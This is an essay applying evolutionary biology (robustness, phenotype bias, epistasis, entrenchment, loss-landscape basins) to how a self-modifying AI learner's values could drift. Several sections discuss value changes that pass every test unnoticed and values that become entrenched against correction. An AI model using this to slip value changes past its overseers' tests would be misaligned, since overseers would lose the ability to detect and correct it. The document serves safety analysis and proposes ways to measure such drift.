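Viable states usually differ in how well they perform, and a large population may abandon the best ones. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) model this very simply in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*. Suppose a fast type makes 10 copies in the time that a slow type makes 2, but any copying error turns the fast type into the slow one, while errors don't affect the slow type. The slow type wins once fewer than one in five of the fast type's copies are correct. For a sequence of 20 letters, this happens when the accuracy per letter falls below about 92%. Tejero and colleagues argue that this is ordinary natural selection, rather than mutation overpowering selection as some biologists have described it, because success depends on copying speed multiplied by robustness.

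For peaks with sloping sides, Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula. The genotype is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Fitness, counted in offspring per parent, has a maximum of *f* at one point and falls off around it as a bell curve of width *s*. Each offspring differs from its parent by a random amount, typically *σ*, in every dimension. Selection narrows the cloud of offspring and mutation widens it again, until its variance *c* satisfies

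*c* = *cs*²/(*c* + *s*²) + *σ*²

The first term on the right is the variance left after selection. Solving for *c* and averaging fitness over the cloud gives the population's growth factor per generation:

*λ* = *f* × [2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))]^(*d*/2), with *ν* = *σ*²/*s*²

The bracket is the price of mutation, and it depends only on how large the mutations are relative to the width of the peak.

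In a ten-dimensional example, one population sits on a tall, narrow peak (*f* = 10, *s* = 1) and another on a peak half as high and five times as wide (*f* = 5, *s* = 5). With small mutations (*σ* = 0.1), the population on the tall peak grows by a factor of 6.1 per generation and the one on the broad peak by 4.5, so the population on the tall peak wins. With *σ* = 0.5, the factors are 0.84 and 3.0, so the population on the broad peak wins, and the one on the tall peak would die out even without a competitor. The winner changes at a *σ* of about 0.17. In 1,000 dimensions, it changes at about 0.0017, because every dimension adds another way for offspring to miss the peak.

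Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, observed such a reversal in two populations of an animal virus. One reproduced faster, but the average harmful mutation reduced its fitness about seven times as much as it reduced the other's. The faster population won under normal conditions. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, the slower, more robust population won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second chemical had a similar effect. These were harsh conditions, since the highest doses of the first chemical cut the virus's yield about a thousandfold.

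Flatness may matter little at lower mutation rates. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks outcompeted populations on flat ones in every pairing but one, although the two kinds replicated at comparable rates overall. The exception occurred at a mutation rate very close to the highest the steep population could withstand.

A learner's value can therefore spread without improving performance, if the designs that carry it tolerate careless changes better. An overseer who can reduce the size of the changes may be able to reverse the outcome, as going from *σ* = 0.5 to 0.1 does in the example. But the formula assumes that a change and its reverse are equally likely. Harris considers this reasonable for DNA but not for AI systems that design their successors, and develops a different model for those. Survival of the flattest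 describes accidental damage among competing copies better than it describes deliberate redesign. Trained neural networks also have flat regions, but a single training run involves no competition between populations.

### The arrival of the frequent

A lineage can't adopt a state that has never appeared, however good it would be. Some traits appear far more often than others because many more genotypes produce them. Biologists call this phenotype bias. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2013), in *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, found that for 12-letter RNA it takes 47% of the structures to account for 95% of the sequences that fold. For 15-letter RNA it takes only 23%.

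Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out what this does to the order in which traits appear. Let *φ* be the probability that a random mutation turns the current trait into some new trait. A population of *N* individuals with *L* letters each, which mutate at a rate *m* per letter, produces about *NLmφ* carriers of the new trait per generation. If the population is diverse, the median time until the first one appears is

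*T* = ln 2 / (*NLmφ*)

If nearly all individuals are identical, they keep producing the same mutants, and the population has to drift to new genotypes to find others. *T* then no longer depends on *N*, but it is still proportional to 1/*φ*. The trait's overall frequency, the share of all genotypes that produce it, is a rough guide to *φ*, so discovery time scales roughly as 1/frequency. This effect applies even to a lone learner.

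Schaper and Louis simulated 20-letter RNA, which has 11,219 possible structures. They kept a population of 100 sequences on one of the most common structures, let the sequences drift for two billion generations, and recorded which other structures appeared. The most frequent new structures took about a thousand generations to appear. More than 42% of the structures one mutation away from some sequence with the starting structure never appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take over 10¹³ generations, ten orders of magnitude longer than the most frequent ones took.

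They then let selection act on populations of 12-letter RNA in which two structures were fitter than the starting one. Mutations produced the first about 45 times as often as the second. The first structure usually took over, even when the second was much fitter. Higher mutation rates made the second structure appear in more populations, though usually after many carriers of the first had appeared.

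Schaper and Louis distinguish the arrival of the frequent from survival of the flattest, which describes where a population settles once mutation and selection have balanced. The arrival of the frequent happens long before that balance. It makes some outcomes improbable within a given time, so the constraint weakens as the time horizon grows.

Suppose one random edit in a hundred gives a learner value B and one in a million gives it value C, and both are viable. The median wait is 69 attempts for B and about 693,000 for C, and the chance that C comes first is about one in 10,000. It makes little difference whether C would work better. An observer could find B in advance by trying a few hundred edits on a copy, and an overseer could reject every version that has it. But the learner could still keep searching, and would probably reach C if it ran for millions of attempts.

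How common an outcome is near the starting point matters more for the next change than how common it is overall. In the simulations of 20-letter sequences, almost a quarter of all structures could not be reached by a single mutation from any sequence in the starting network, though some of these structures were common elsewhere. A survey of which values are typical of learners in general could therefore mislead anyone trying to forecast a particular learner's next value.

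### Simplicity bias

Frequent traits tend to be simple. Suppose a genotype has *L* two-way settings and some trait requires specific values for only *k* of them. The other *L* − *k* settings are free, so 2^(*L*−*k*) genotypes produce the trait, a fraction 2^(−*k*) of the total. A trait that requires ten more settings is about a thousand times rarer. *Emergence* (2025) cites Johnston and colleagues' finding that many genotype–phenotype maps are exponentially biased towards traits with short descriptions, including symmetrical shapes. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) notes that neural networks are also biased towards simpler functions.

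The general result only sets an upper limit on how probable an output can be. The probability is at most about 2^(−*aC*−*b*), where *C* is the length of the output's shortest description and *a* and *b* are constants of the map. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, but simple ones can be rare too, so a drifting learner won't necessarily end up with simple values. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines outputs that are both simple and rare. It finds that they do little to weaken explanations of why biological forms are so often symmetrical, since a bias towards simplicity remains. They are a serious problem for forecasting time series, because a forecaster who relies on simplicity will give high probability to many continuations that hardly ever occur. Someone who ranked a learner's possible future values by simplicity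 would face the same problem. They could rule out most of the complicated values but would still have to measure which of the simple ones the learner's edits produce.

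## How robustness affects which new traits are near

Organisms have produced an enormous variety of new traits even though they tolerate many mutations. A system that tolerates most changes to its parts seems unlikely to produce anything new, because most changes to it do nothing. Biologists disagree about whether this tolerance, called robustness, helps or hinders evolvability, the capacity to produce new, heritable and potentially useful traits. The same question arises for self-modifying learners, because large populations of them would gather in robust states and developers would usually prefer robust systems anyway. Robustness could make new values either harder or easier for these learners to reach.

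### One genotype or the whole network

Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, argues that the paradox disappears once we define robustness and evolvability separately for genotypes and phenotypes. A genotype's robustness is the share of its single-change neighbours that have the same phenotype, and its evolvability is the number of different new phenotypes among its other neighbours. A phenotype's robustness is the average robustness of the genotypes that produce it, and its evolvability is the number of different new phenotypes one change away from at least one of them.

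Suppose ten genotypes produce phenotype A, and each has 60 new phenotypes next to it. A million genotypes produce phenotype B, and each has only 30 new phenotypes next to it. Any single genotype of B is less evolvable than any of A. But A as a whole borders on at most 600 new phenotypes, while B could border on millions if its genotypes are next to different phenotypes, or on only 30 if they are all next to the same ones.

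Wagner tested this with a computer model that folds 30-letter RNA sequences, each with 90 neighbours. The rank correlation between robustness and evolvability, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.64 across 75,000 sequences and +0.55 across 25,000 folded structures. The number of sequences per structure varied about 1,600-fold, while the robustness of sequences varied only 37-fold, so differences in network size outweighed differences in robustness between individual sequences. Neighbourhoods also overlapped less than one might expect. In samples of 100 sequences with the same structure, the number of different new structures nearby was typically 60% of what it would have been with no overlap.

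The +0.55 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks were too large to search completely, so Wagner estimated a structure's evolvability by multiplying the count from 100 sequences by the structure's frequency. Robust structures are usually frequent, so multiplying by frequency pushes the correlation up.

Wagner's simulated populations avoid this problem. Each began as 500 copies of one sequence and had to keep its structure while mutating. After ten generations, populations with a structure that one sequence in 1,000 produces had 2,118 different new structures within one mutation, compared with 874 for a structure that one in a million produces. The more common structure also led over time in populations of ten with few mutations, which move through the network almost like a lone learner. The rarer structure is more fragile, so more of its mutations fail. Across 4,000 structures,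 however, the correlation between how common a structure was and how many different new structures were nearby was only 0.27.

A lineage also can't reach the whole border if its network is split into disconnected pieces, as RNA networks often are. Srivastava and colleagues count only the new phenotypes next to one connected piece, which better measures what a learner can reach from where it is.

Other measures give different results. Greenbury and colleagues, in their work on protein assembly, mention one that asks how likely two function-changing mutations are to produce different phenotypes. In RNA, this likelihood doesn't correlate with robustness. Wei and Zhang (2017), in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, prove that the positive relation holds on average even in random genotype–phenotype maps, so it doesn't depend on anything special about RNA. But Syrowatka,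 in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, uses models with traits on different measurement scales and concludes that the relation depends on the mechanisms that shape the map. This is a difficulty for values because, while some may differ in kind, like RNA structures, others are matters of degree, such as how much risk a learner accepts, and we learn little about those by counting distinct outcomes.

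### Gene circuits

*Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* (Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner, 2007) models circuits of genes that switch one another on and off. The genotype is the circuit's wiring, and the phenotype is the stable on/off pattern it settles into. A circuit is viable if it settles into the required pattern. Only about five in a billion random 20-gene circuits are viable, but single changes to the wiring link most or all of these into one network. The robustness of viable circuits ranges from 0.3% to 98%.

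In *Innovation and robustness in complex regulatory gene networks* (2007), the same researchers compared 3,000 eight-gene circuits. The more robust a circuit was, the fewer nearby circuits had a new pattern (correlation −0.55). They also took pairs of circuits with the same pattern and similar robustness but very different wiring, and listed the new patterns within three changes of each. On average, 73% of these patterns appeared near only one of the two circuits. When they counted only patterns one change away, the figure was about 40%.

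Two versions of a learner could pass the same tests and be equally robust, but respond differently to the same further training. An observer who knew only their scores could not predict which new values were near each version.

A few changes can completely alter an RNA structure, but a circuit's wiring has to change by about half the maximum possible amount before most of the possible patterns appear. Until then, new patterns tend to resemble the original. If learners are like circuits, values close to the current ones will appear first, even in a very large viable region.

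### When robustness speeds up a search

Wagner's counts show how many new traits are nearby but not how quickly a lineage finds a particular one. In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) model how long it takes to find the one alternative phenotype that a change in the environment has made useful. A mutation has probability *q* of being neutral, meaning that it leaves the phenotype unchanged, so *q* measures robustness. Otherwise the mutation leads to one of *K* phenotypes next to the current genotype, out of *P* alternatives overall. Each neutral mutation draws a new set of *K* neighbours.

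For a lone learner that discards every failed edit, the answer is short enough to derive. The desired trait is next to a given state with probability *K*/*P*, so the learner passes through *P*/*K* − 1 unsuitable states on average before it reaches a suitable one. Leaving each takes 1/*q* attempts. From the first suitable state it then needs another *P*/(1 − *q*) attempts on average, allowing for the chance that a neutral edit carries it away again. The expected total is

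*T* = *P*/(1 − *q*) + (*P*/*K* − 1)/*q*

Robustness increases the first term and reduces the second. If every alternative is next to every state (*K* = *P*), the second term vanishes and robustness only causes delay. With *P* = 100, the expected numbers of attempts are:

| Robustness *q* | All 100 alternatives nearby | Only 5 nearby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2,001 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 301 |
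| 0.3 | 143 | 206 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 238 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,021 |

A fragile learner with few alternatives nearby stays in one place and keeps trying the same few changes, while a very robust one moves freely but rarely does anything new. In this simple version, the best *q* is always below one half.

Draghi and colleagues find the same pattern in populations, which adapt fastest at intermediate robustness when *K* is smaller than *P*. They estimate that a 40-letter RNA sequence has about 19 new structures next to it, out of more than 60,000, so RNA easily meets this condition. A neutral mutation replaces about 30% of those neighboring structures. Larger populations and higher mutation rates make it more likely that robustness simply slows adaptation, presumably because such populations already contain variants next to the useful trait. But they also make it more likely that robustness increases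 the variety of new traits that mutations produce in each generation.

Wagner also measured how long searches for a particular structure took, and found almost no correlation (0.01) with the robustness of the starting sequence. Those searches could change structure freely and typically passed through 63 other structures before reaching the target, so the starting point soon stopped mattering. A learner that has to keep doing its present job is closer to the model of Draghi and colleagues.

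*Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) reports that genetic robustness made it easier for laboratory virus populations to evolve heat tolerance. Draghi and colleagues object that comparing only high- and low-robustness strains can't show whether evolvability peaks at intermediate robustness.

### Unequal edits, similar neighbours and mixed lineages

Wagner treated all mutations as equally likely, but some letter changes are more common in nature. Partha and Raman (2014), in *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, weighted each mutation by its likelihood. The correlation between the robustness and evolvability of structures fell from 0.68 to 0.49 with realistic weights, and to 0.39 with extreme weights. The common mutations were more often neutral, so equal weights had understated robustness and overstated evolvability. Sequences made mostly of the letters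 A and U were more robust and less evolvable than ordinary ones. This held for structures as well as single sequences, so more robust phenotypes are not always more evolvable.

A learner's edits should be sampled in the proportions in which it makes them, because a uniform sample could include many new values that its usual edits almost never produce.

Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, compared three biological maps from genotype to phenotype with random versions that kept the number of genotypes per phenotype but shuffled their positions. Large neutral networks form because genotypes with the same phenotype cluster, much as functional enzymes do. But the new phenotypes next to one genotype also resemble those next to its neutral neighbours, so each neutral step brings fewer new phenotypes within reach.

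Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, adds a further trade-off. In simulations reported in *Conflicting effects of recombination on the evolvability and robustness* (Klug and Krug, 2022), more recombination always sped up the discovery of new genotypes when all genotypes were viable, but not always when some were lethal. Recombination draws a population towards robust genotypes, and beyond some point this can slow exploration. A team that builds new agents by combining code from several working versions might face the same trade-off.

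How evolvable a robust system is also depends on what makes it robust. Redundant systems have identical spare parts, while degenerate systems have different parts whose functions partly overlap, so one can stand in for another in some situations but not all. In simulations of proteins that each contribute to two traits, Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degeneracy*, found that purely redundant systems had very low evolvability and that degenerate ones were often orders of magnitude more evolvable. Neither the size nor the shape of the neutral networks explained the difference, which counts against treating a large network as sufficient for evolvability. Losing a part changes a degenerate system more than a redundant one, because it alters which failures the remaining parts can cover.

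### Edits that pass every test

Software is less brittle than Ciliberti and colleagues suggested when they contrasted it with living things and said that changing one component often leads to disaster. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018) made random edits that deleted, copied or swapped existing code in 22 programs, including 14 production projects, with more than 150,000 lines of code in total. They then ran the programs' 23,151 tests. On average, 36.8% of the edits left a program that passed all its tests, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. The result held for several programming languages and depended little on how much of the code the tests covered.

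A program of any size allows thousands of such edits, so each version has far more neutral neighbours than a connected network typically needs. The experiment measured individual edits, not a whole network, but its results make large neutral networks in code very plausible.

"Neutral" here means only that the tests found no difference. Schulte and colleagues give the example of two programs that return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the three, while the other sorts the list and returns its first element. They agree on every list of three, so tests that use three numbers, as the specification requires, can't distinguish them. But given a list of four, only the second program takes the last number into account.

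The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs, left out a test that would have exposed each bug, and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed the omitted test, so random edits had changed behaviour that the remaining tests did not cover. These changes were improvements, but the same tests would also have accepted some harmful changes. A program counted as a success if even one of its 5,000 variants passed the omitted test, so the experiment gives little idea of how common such changes are.

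### Hidden variation in values

Biologists use the term cryptic variation for genetic differences that have little or no visible effect under present conditions but can show up under others. Rajon (2013) explains that it accumulates because selection cannot act strongly on hidden effects, and that a later change can reveal it in full. Cryptic variation might speed up adaptation even in a population without genetic diversity in the usual sense, so a single line of learners could carry it too.

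Tests can miss two kinds of variation in a learner's values. Its aims may already have changed, but only in situations that no test covers, and broader tests can detect this. Or a neutral edit may have left its aims the same but put it one step away from different ones. The current version then behaves no differently, so a developer has to edit copies of the learner further and check whether their aims change.

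Robustness allows more changes of both kinds. If two learners each attempt 100 edits, a robust one might keep 40 and a fragile one only 10, with both still passing every test. If one in 50 kept edits changes what the learner aims at in some untested situation, the robust learner has a 55% chance of at least one such change, compared with 18% for the fragile one.

The comparison assumes that kept edits are equally likely to affect values in both learners, which may be false. If the first learner is robust because most of its edits fall on unused code or identical backups, those edits may not affect any behavior, tested or untested. Robustness widens the set of reachable values only if neutral edits alter how the system works or which variants are one edit away. It hides movement within that set only if the tests don't cover the values that change. Adding tests for those values would make some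 previously neutral edits fail, so the learner would score as less robust even though it hadn't changed.

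## How earlier changes open and close later ones

A neutral edit, which leaves a learner's behaviour unchanged, can still alter what its next edit will do. Biologists call it epistasis when the effect of one change depends on which others are already present. The changes a lineage can survive therefore depend on the changes it has already undergone.

Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014), in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, measure epistasis by comparing different orders of change. Let *f*₀ be the original fitness, *f*₁ and *f*₂ the fitness after either of two changes alone, and *f*₁₂ the fitness after both. Then

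*E* = [log *f*₁₂ − log *f*₂] − [log *f*₁ − log *f*₀]

The first bracket is the effect of change 1 when it comes after change 2, and the second is its effect when it comes first. If *E* is zero, the order makes no difference. If the brackets have opposite signs, change 1 helps in one order and harms in the other. *Fluctuations and the limit of predictability in protein evolution* (2024) notes that this case, called sign epistasis, lets evolution explore different pathways.

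For longer histories, Shah and colleagues take a change out of its actual place and insert it earlier or later. A change is contingent on earlier ones if it would have been more harmful without them. Later changes entrench it if they make it more costly to undo. Both happen to the value *v* when the learner with three settings (*a*, *v*, *t*) takes its four-step route around the gap:

(0,0,0) → (0,0,1) → (0,1,1) → (1,1,1) → (1,1,0)

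The learner survives the change of value only because it has the tolerance *t*. In the next two states, it could still switch its value back. In the last state it can't, because the tolerance is gone and its new method *a* doesn't match the old value.

A feature can become entrenched without ever having been useful. Park (2022), in *The Possible and the Accessible*, gives the example of two proteins that happen to stick together. Mutations often produce water-repelling amino acids, which are harmful on an exposed surface but harmless where the partner protein covers them. As these amino acids accumulate there, separating the proteins becomes harmful. A value that a learner picked up by accident could similarly become hard to remove if later parts of the system came to rely on it.

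### An influenza protein from 1968 to 2007

Influenza evolves fast enough for researchers to trace the changes. Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013), in *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*, studied the nucleoprotein, a scaffold for the virus's genetic material, in a strain from 1968 and another from 2007. The most probable path between the two has 39 mutations. These could have occurred in more than 10⁴⁶ orders, but sequences exist for every year, so the researchers could confidently identify 25 of the proteins along the path. They built these 25 and found that all of them worked, as Maynard Smith's word game requires.

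They also put each mutation alone into the 1968 protein. Most did little harm, but three sharply reduced the protein's activity. Two of these cut the virus's growth more than 1,000-fold and the third more than 20-fold, although all three had spread in nature without apparent harm.

The main explanation is stability. The protein works about equally well at any melting temperature above roughly 43°C, but its activity falls steeply below that. The 1968 protein was only just above this threshold, and each of the three mutations lowers the melting temperature by 3.6 to 4.9 degrees. Another mutation, N334H (the 334th amino acid changes from N to H), raises it by 4.4 degrees. N334H had little effect on activity alone, but it restored activity when combined with any of the three, even though none of the mutated amino acids touch one another.

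A protein can lose only so much stability, so a mutation that reduces it can rule out another that would reduce it further. The harmful mutation L259S spread at about the same time as N334H, which offset its effect. R384G came later, after L259S had reversed and restored some stability. Even then, the virus needed a further mutation, E375G, to grow fully. E375G slightly reduces stability, so it may help by balancing the electric charge on the protein's surface instead. V280A followed M136I, which increased stability.

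All three harmful mutations lie in parts of the protein that immune cells recognise, and they may have helped the virus to escape those cells. If so, these useful changes could occur only after others that had no visible benefit of their own. The experiment was designed to detect contingency and provides less evidence about entrenchment, but five of the 39 steps were reversals, so at least some changes remained easy to undo.

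A learner's values could also depend on a general reserve, such as spare capacity or more forgiving error handling, which might make many value changes survivable without changing any values directly. The order in which a developer trains a model on different material might have the same effect. An overseer who inspected only the edits that affect values would miss the edit that made them possible.

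### Interactions that follow a simple rule

The order in which changes happen can matter a great deal and its effects can still be predictable. In *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis*, Birgy, Roussel and colleagues (2026) made more than 14,000 variants of an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics such as amoxicillin. Each variant had one or two changes within the same stretch of 11 amino acids. Of the 209 possible single changes, 72 were fatal in every combination. About 90% of the rest had effects that clearly depended on how fit the enzyme already was.

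A model with one threshold accounts for most of this. Every mutation adds a fixed amount to the folding energy Δ*G*, whatever else has changed, and the share of the enzyme that folds correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ*G*/*RT*))

where lower energy means greater stability and *RT* is about 0.62 kcal/mol at body temperature. Birgy and colleagues estimate that the original enzyme has a Δ*G* of −4.5, so 99.9% of it folds. A mutation that adds 3 reduces this to 92%. Two such mutations reduce it to 8%, whereas 85% would fold if each simply removed its own share.

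A stabilising mutation that lowers the energy by 2 makes almost no difference to the original enzyme, but it raises the folded share of the double mutant from 8% to 69%. If it came first and the two harmful mutations followed, undoing it would reduce the folded share from 69% to 8%. The stabilising mutation would then be entrenched, although it was neutral when it arrived and its effect on the energy never changed.

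The model's predictions of epistasis had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the measurements. When Birgy and colleagues fitted it only to single mutants, the correlation was still between 0.6 and 0.7. The largest errors mostly involved amino acids close to each other, where one change could compensate for the other's electric charge, for example. A statistical model trained on the enzyme's distant relatives recovered part of the pattern, mainly whether an interaction was positive or negative. Birgy and colleagues conclude that the causes of epistasis are long-lasting and that the landscape is "rather smooth".

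If a learner's viability depends on a few reserves of this kind, someone could forecast the effects of untried combinations of edits by measuring the reserves and the effect of each edit alone. The enzyme results may be unusually favourable, though, because the 11 amino acids are outside the part of the enzyme that attacks the antibiotic, where Birgy and colleagues expect their model to do worse.

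### How quickly knowledge of a mutation goes out of date

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, followed the effects of mutations over some 700 million years. They studied the 76-amino-acid part of steroid hormone receptors that binds to DNA. They inferred the sequences of seven ancestral versions from those of living species, then built these seven proteins and two present-day ones. In each of the nine, they tried all 19 alternative amino acids at every position and measured how well each variant worked, using yeast cells that glow more brightly when the protein works better.

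Sixty percent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different proteins, and 22% were harmful in some and beneficial in others. Only 5% had a consistent effect that left the protein working. On average, each change that spread during evolution altered the effects of about 60 possible mutations. For 92% of the mutations whose effects varied, a steady random drift with no preferred direction best described the variation.

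Each mutation drifts at its own rate, which gives it a memory half-life. This is the divergence (the percentage of positions at which two proteins differ) at which the mutation's effect in one protein explains only half of the variation in its effect in the other. The shortest half-lives were about 3%, or roughly two changes among 76 amino acids. Half-lives above 100% are extrapolations and mean that the effect hardly drifts at all. To show what this does to forecasts, Park and colleagues compared an early receptor with a human one that differs from it by 42%:

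| Memory half-life | Share of mutations | Variation in human effects explained by the early receptor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50% | About 25% | 10% |
| 50–200% | 20% | 68% |
| Above 200% | 54% | 98% |

The high figure in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because roughly a third of all mutations destroyed the protein's function in all nine versions, which made their effects easy to predict from one version to another.

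Evolution could use mutations with short half-lives only for brief periods. Of those that were acceptable in the early receptor, 90% became unacceptable in at least one descendant, while 55% of those that were unacceptable became acceptable in at least one. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) reports that another team found similar drift in the coronavirus spike protein, again at different speeds for different positions.

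These results don't necessarily contradict the smooth landscape of the antibiotic-resistance enzyme, because the studies measured different things. Park and colleagues first corrected for differences in how active the nine proteins were. This removes much of the kind of threshold effect that dominates in the enzyme, so the drift they report comes from more specific interactions. Their proteins also differed at many positions, whereas Birgy and colleagues never combined more than two changes.

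Experiments that combine only a few mutations can miss most of the epistasis (interactions between mutations) in a protein. In *Selection for Protein Stability Enriches for Epistatic Interactions*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2018) simulated proteins of 400 amino acids whose stability depended on single amino acids and on pairs. Adding the separate effects of two mutations predicted the double mutant's stability almost perfectly, yet none of the evolved proteins would have folded without the contributions from pairs. Two mutations affect only the pairs that include a mutated amino acid, and each further mutation affects more pairs. Far from the starting sequence, the variance due to epistasis was almost 50 times the estimate from double mutants. Developers who tested a learner's edits two at a time could likewise wrongly conclude that order hardly matters in a long series of edits.

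### Whether neutral changes become hard to undo

Researchers disagree more sharply about entrenchment, in which later changes make an earlier one harder to reverse. Shah and colleagues simulated a bacterial protein of 238 amino acids that had to stay close to its original stability, and followed 100 lineages through 50 changes each. Average fitness fell by only about 0.05% over the 50 changes. Each change was nearly neutral when it spread, but it would typically have been too harmful to spread earlier, and it became increasingly harmful to reverse as later changes accumulated.

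Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, find little of this. They began with an earlier simulation method that scores sequences using a Potts model, a statistical model of which amino acids occur together in thousands of related proteins. In their main example, these relatives include receptors for hormones, neurotransmitters and light, so a simulation can accept changes that suit a protein with a different function.

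To prevent this, the researchers measured the range of the same protein's scores across vertebrate species and rejected every simulated change that moved the score outside that range. Without this rule, a simulated protein's score could leave the range within three changes. When the rule was applied, about 98% of single reversals to the ancestral amino acid kept the score within the range, and reversals raised the score about as often as they lowered it.

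The disagreement is partly about what counts as entrenchment. Shah and colleagues count any increase in the fitness lost by reversing a change. In their simulated population of 10,000, selection will almost certainly remove a mutation that reduces fitness by just 0.2%. Schmelkin and colleagues mainly ask whether the reversed protein is still within its natural range, so they can classify a small extra loss of fitness as harmless.

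This difference matters for correcting a learner's values. A lone learner that only has to keep working can survive a small loss, so mild entrenchment would barely hinder a return to its earlier values. If many copies compete, the same small loss could eliminate every copy that returned to those values.

Schmelkin and colleagues argue that fitness models based on predicted stability leave out interactions that can be detected in natural sequences. But their rule excludes changes with large effects, which may be the most likely to become entrenched. They also accept that interactions among three or more positions could produce more entrenchment than they found.

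*Emergent time scales of epistasis in protein evolution* (Di Bari, Bisardi and colleagues, 2024) also uses a Potts model, but without the limit on the range of scores, and does find contingency and entrenchment. Both emerge at a divergence of about 40–50%, well beyond the roughly 20% that laboratory evolution reaches. Most individual interactions are weak and matter only when many have built up. But timing alone doesn't settle the dispute, because Schmelkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they doubled the length of their simulations to 0.5 changes per position.

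They suggest that strong entrenchment may be a sign that a protein has adapted or that its function has changed. If learners are like proteins in this way, old values would be easier to restore in a learner that has kept the same job than in one whose job has changed repeatedly.

### Measuring the forecast horizon

Measuring how possible changes would affect viability now rules out most of them as the next step, but doesn't tell us which of the others will happen. In the hormone receptors, most possible mutations reduced activity by more than evolution usually allowed, but hardly any of the 79 changes that spread did.

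Steady drift makes such a list go out of date at a rate we can calculate. Suppose an edit currently passes a learner's viability test by a margin of 3 units, and each accepted change elsewhere shifts the edit's effect by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit. After *n* changes, the total shift has a standard deviation of √*n*, so the chance that the edit would still pass is 99.9% after one change, 84% after nine and 62% after 100. If we want to be at least 95% sure that it would pass, we can forecast three changes ahead, or 13 with twice the margin.

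Park and colleagues point out that even if we knew every interaction between mutations, we could not predict long-run evolution, because the fate of each mutation depends on earlier ones that occur partly by chance. An overseer who chooses a learner's edits, or their order, can remove some of this uncertainty. Some totals also stay predictable for longer than individual effects do. Johnson and colleagues describe a long-running experiment in which the rate at which *E. coli* gains fitness has fallen reproducibly over tens of thousands of generations.

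Developers could measure a learner's forecast horizon by applying the same set of edits to copies of several successive versions and recording how quickly the results diverge. They could measure entrenchment by restoring an old value in each version and seeing what breaks. Biologists had to reconstruct extinct proteins to make comparable measurements, but a company may still have its old models. It would need more than two versions, because in the receptor data, drift rates estimated from two proteins were systematically too low and explained only 40% of the variation in the rates estimated from all nine. Rates estimated from five proteins explained 80%.

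The protein half-lives concern whether a mutation leaves the protein working. In a learner, viability and values would need to be measured separately, because an edit could remain safe to run long after its effect on the learner's aims had become unpredictable.

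## Viable regions in the weights of neural networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from genes and proteins. Some of it depends on mutation being mostly undirected, which training is not, so that part may not apply to trained networks.

### How training differs from mutation

Genotypes are discrete, so each has a fixed list of neighbours, but weights vary continuously and have no such list. The nearest equivalent of a chain of viable neighbours is a continuous path through the weights along which the network keeps working. Training moves in finite steps, however, so it can jump across a narrow region where the network fails.

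The direction of the steps matters more. In a network with *d* weights, a random step of length 1 typically moves it only about 1/√*d* along any particular direction. With 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000, whereas a training step can put much of its length into one useful direction. Robustness to random changes is therefore a poor guide to what training can do to a network, and a better guide to the effects of accidental changes, such as rounding errors from compressing the weights. The arrival of the frequent effect is also weaker, because training doesn't have to wait for a rare change to occur by chance if reducing the error leads towards it.

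A training run is a single lineage with no competing copies, so neither the gathering of large populations in robust states nor survival of the flattest applies directly. Training still tends to end in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, whereas a single lineage of random neutral changes does not favor such regions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, cite theoretical work that attributes this tendency to noise. Each training step uses a small random sample of the examples, so the weights keep jittering and leave narrow valleys more easily than wide ones.

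A network's error changes smoothly with its weights, so any sharp limit on viability comes from the test used to judge it. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a small language model, its average error in predicting text rose from 3.05 to 3.13, 3.68 and then 6.08 as they increased the noise in equal steps. Tests that mark each answer right or wrong can hide the start of this decline, because a model can become less sure of a correct answer and still give it.

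### Basins in large language models

Chen and colleagues took a trained model with weights *θ*, drew a random direction *δ* by picking a number from a standard bell curve for every weight, and tested the model at *θ* + *αδ* for increasing *α*. They mainly used tests with right or wrong answers, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. The main models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights.

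The scores hardly changed at first and then collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the knowledge and mathematics scores stayed at 0.76 and 0.84 up to an *α* of 0.0015. The programming score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at an *α* of 0.004, to 0.11 at 0.0055 and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the region of nearly constant performance a basin, and say that scores inside it are literally unchanged. The programming scores fit that description less well than the others because they decline well before the collapse.

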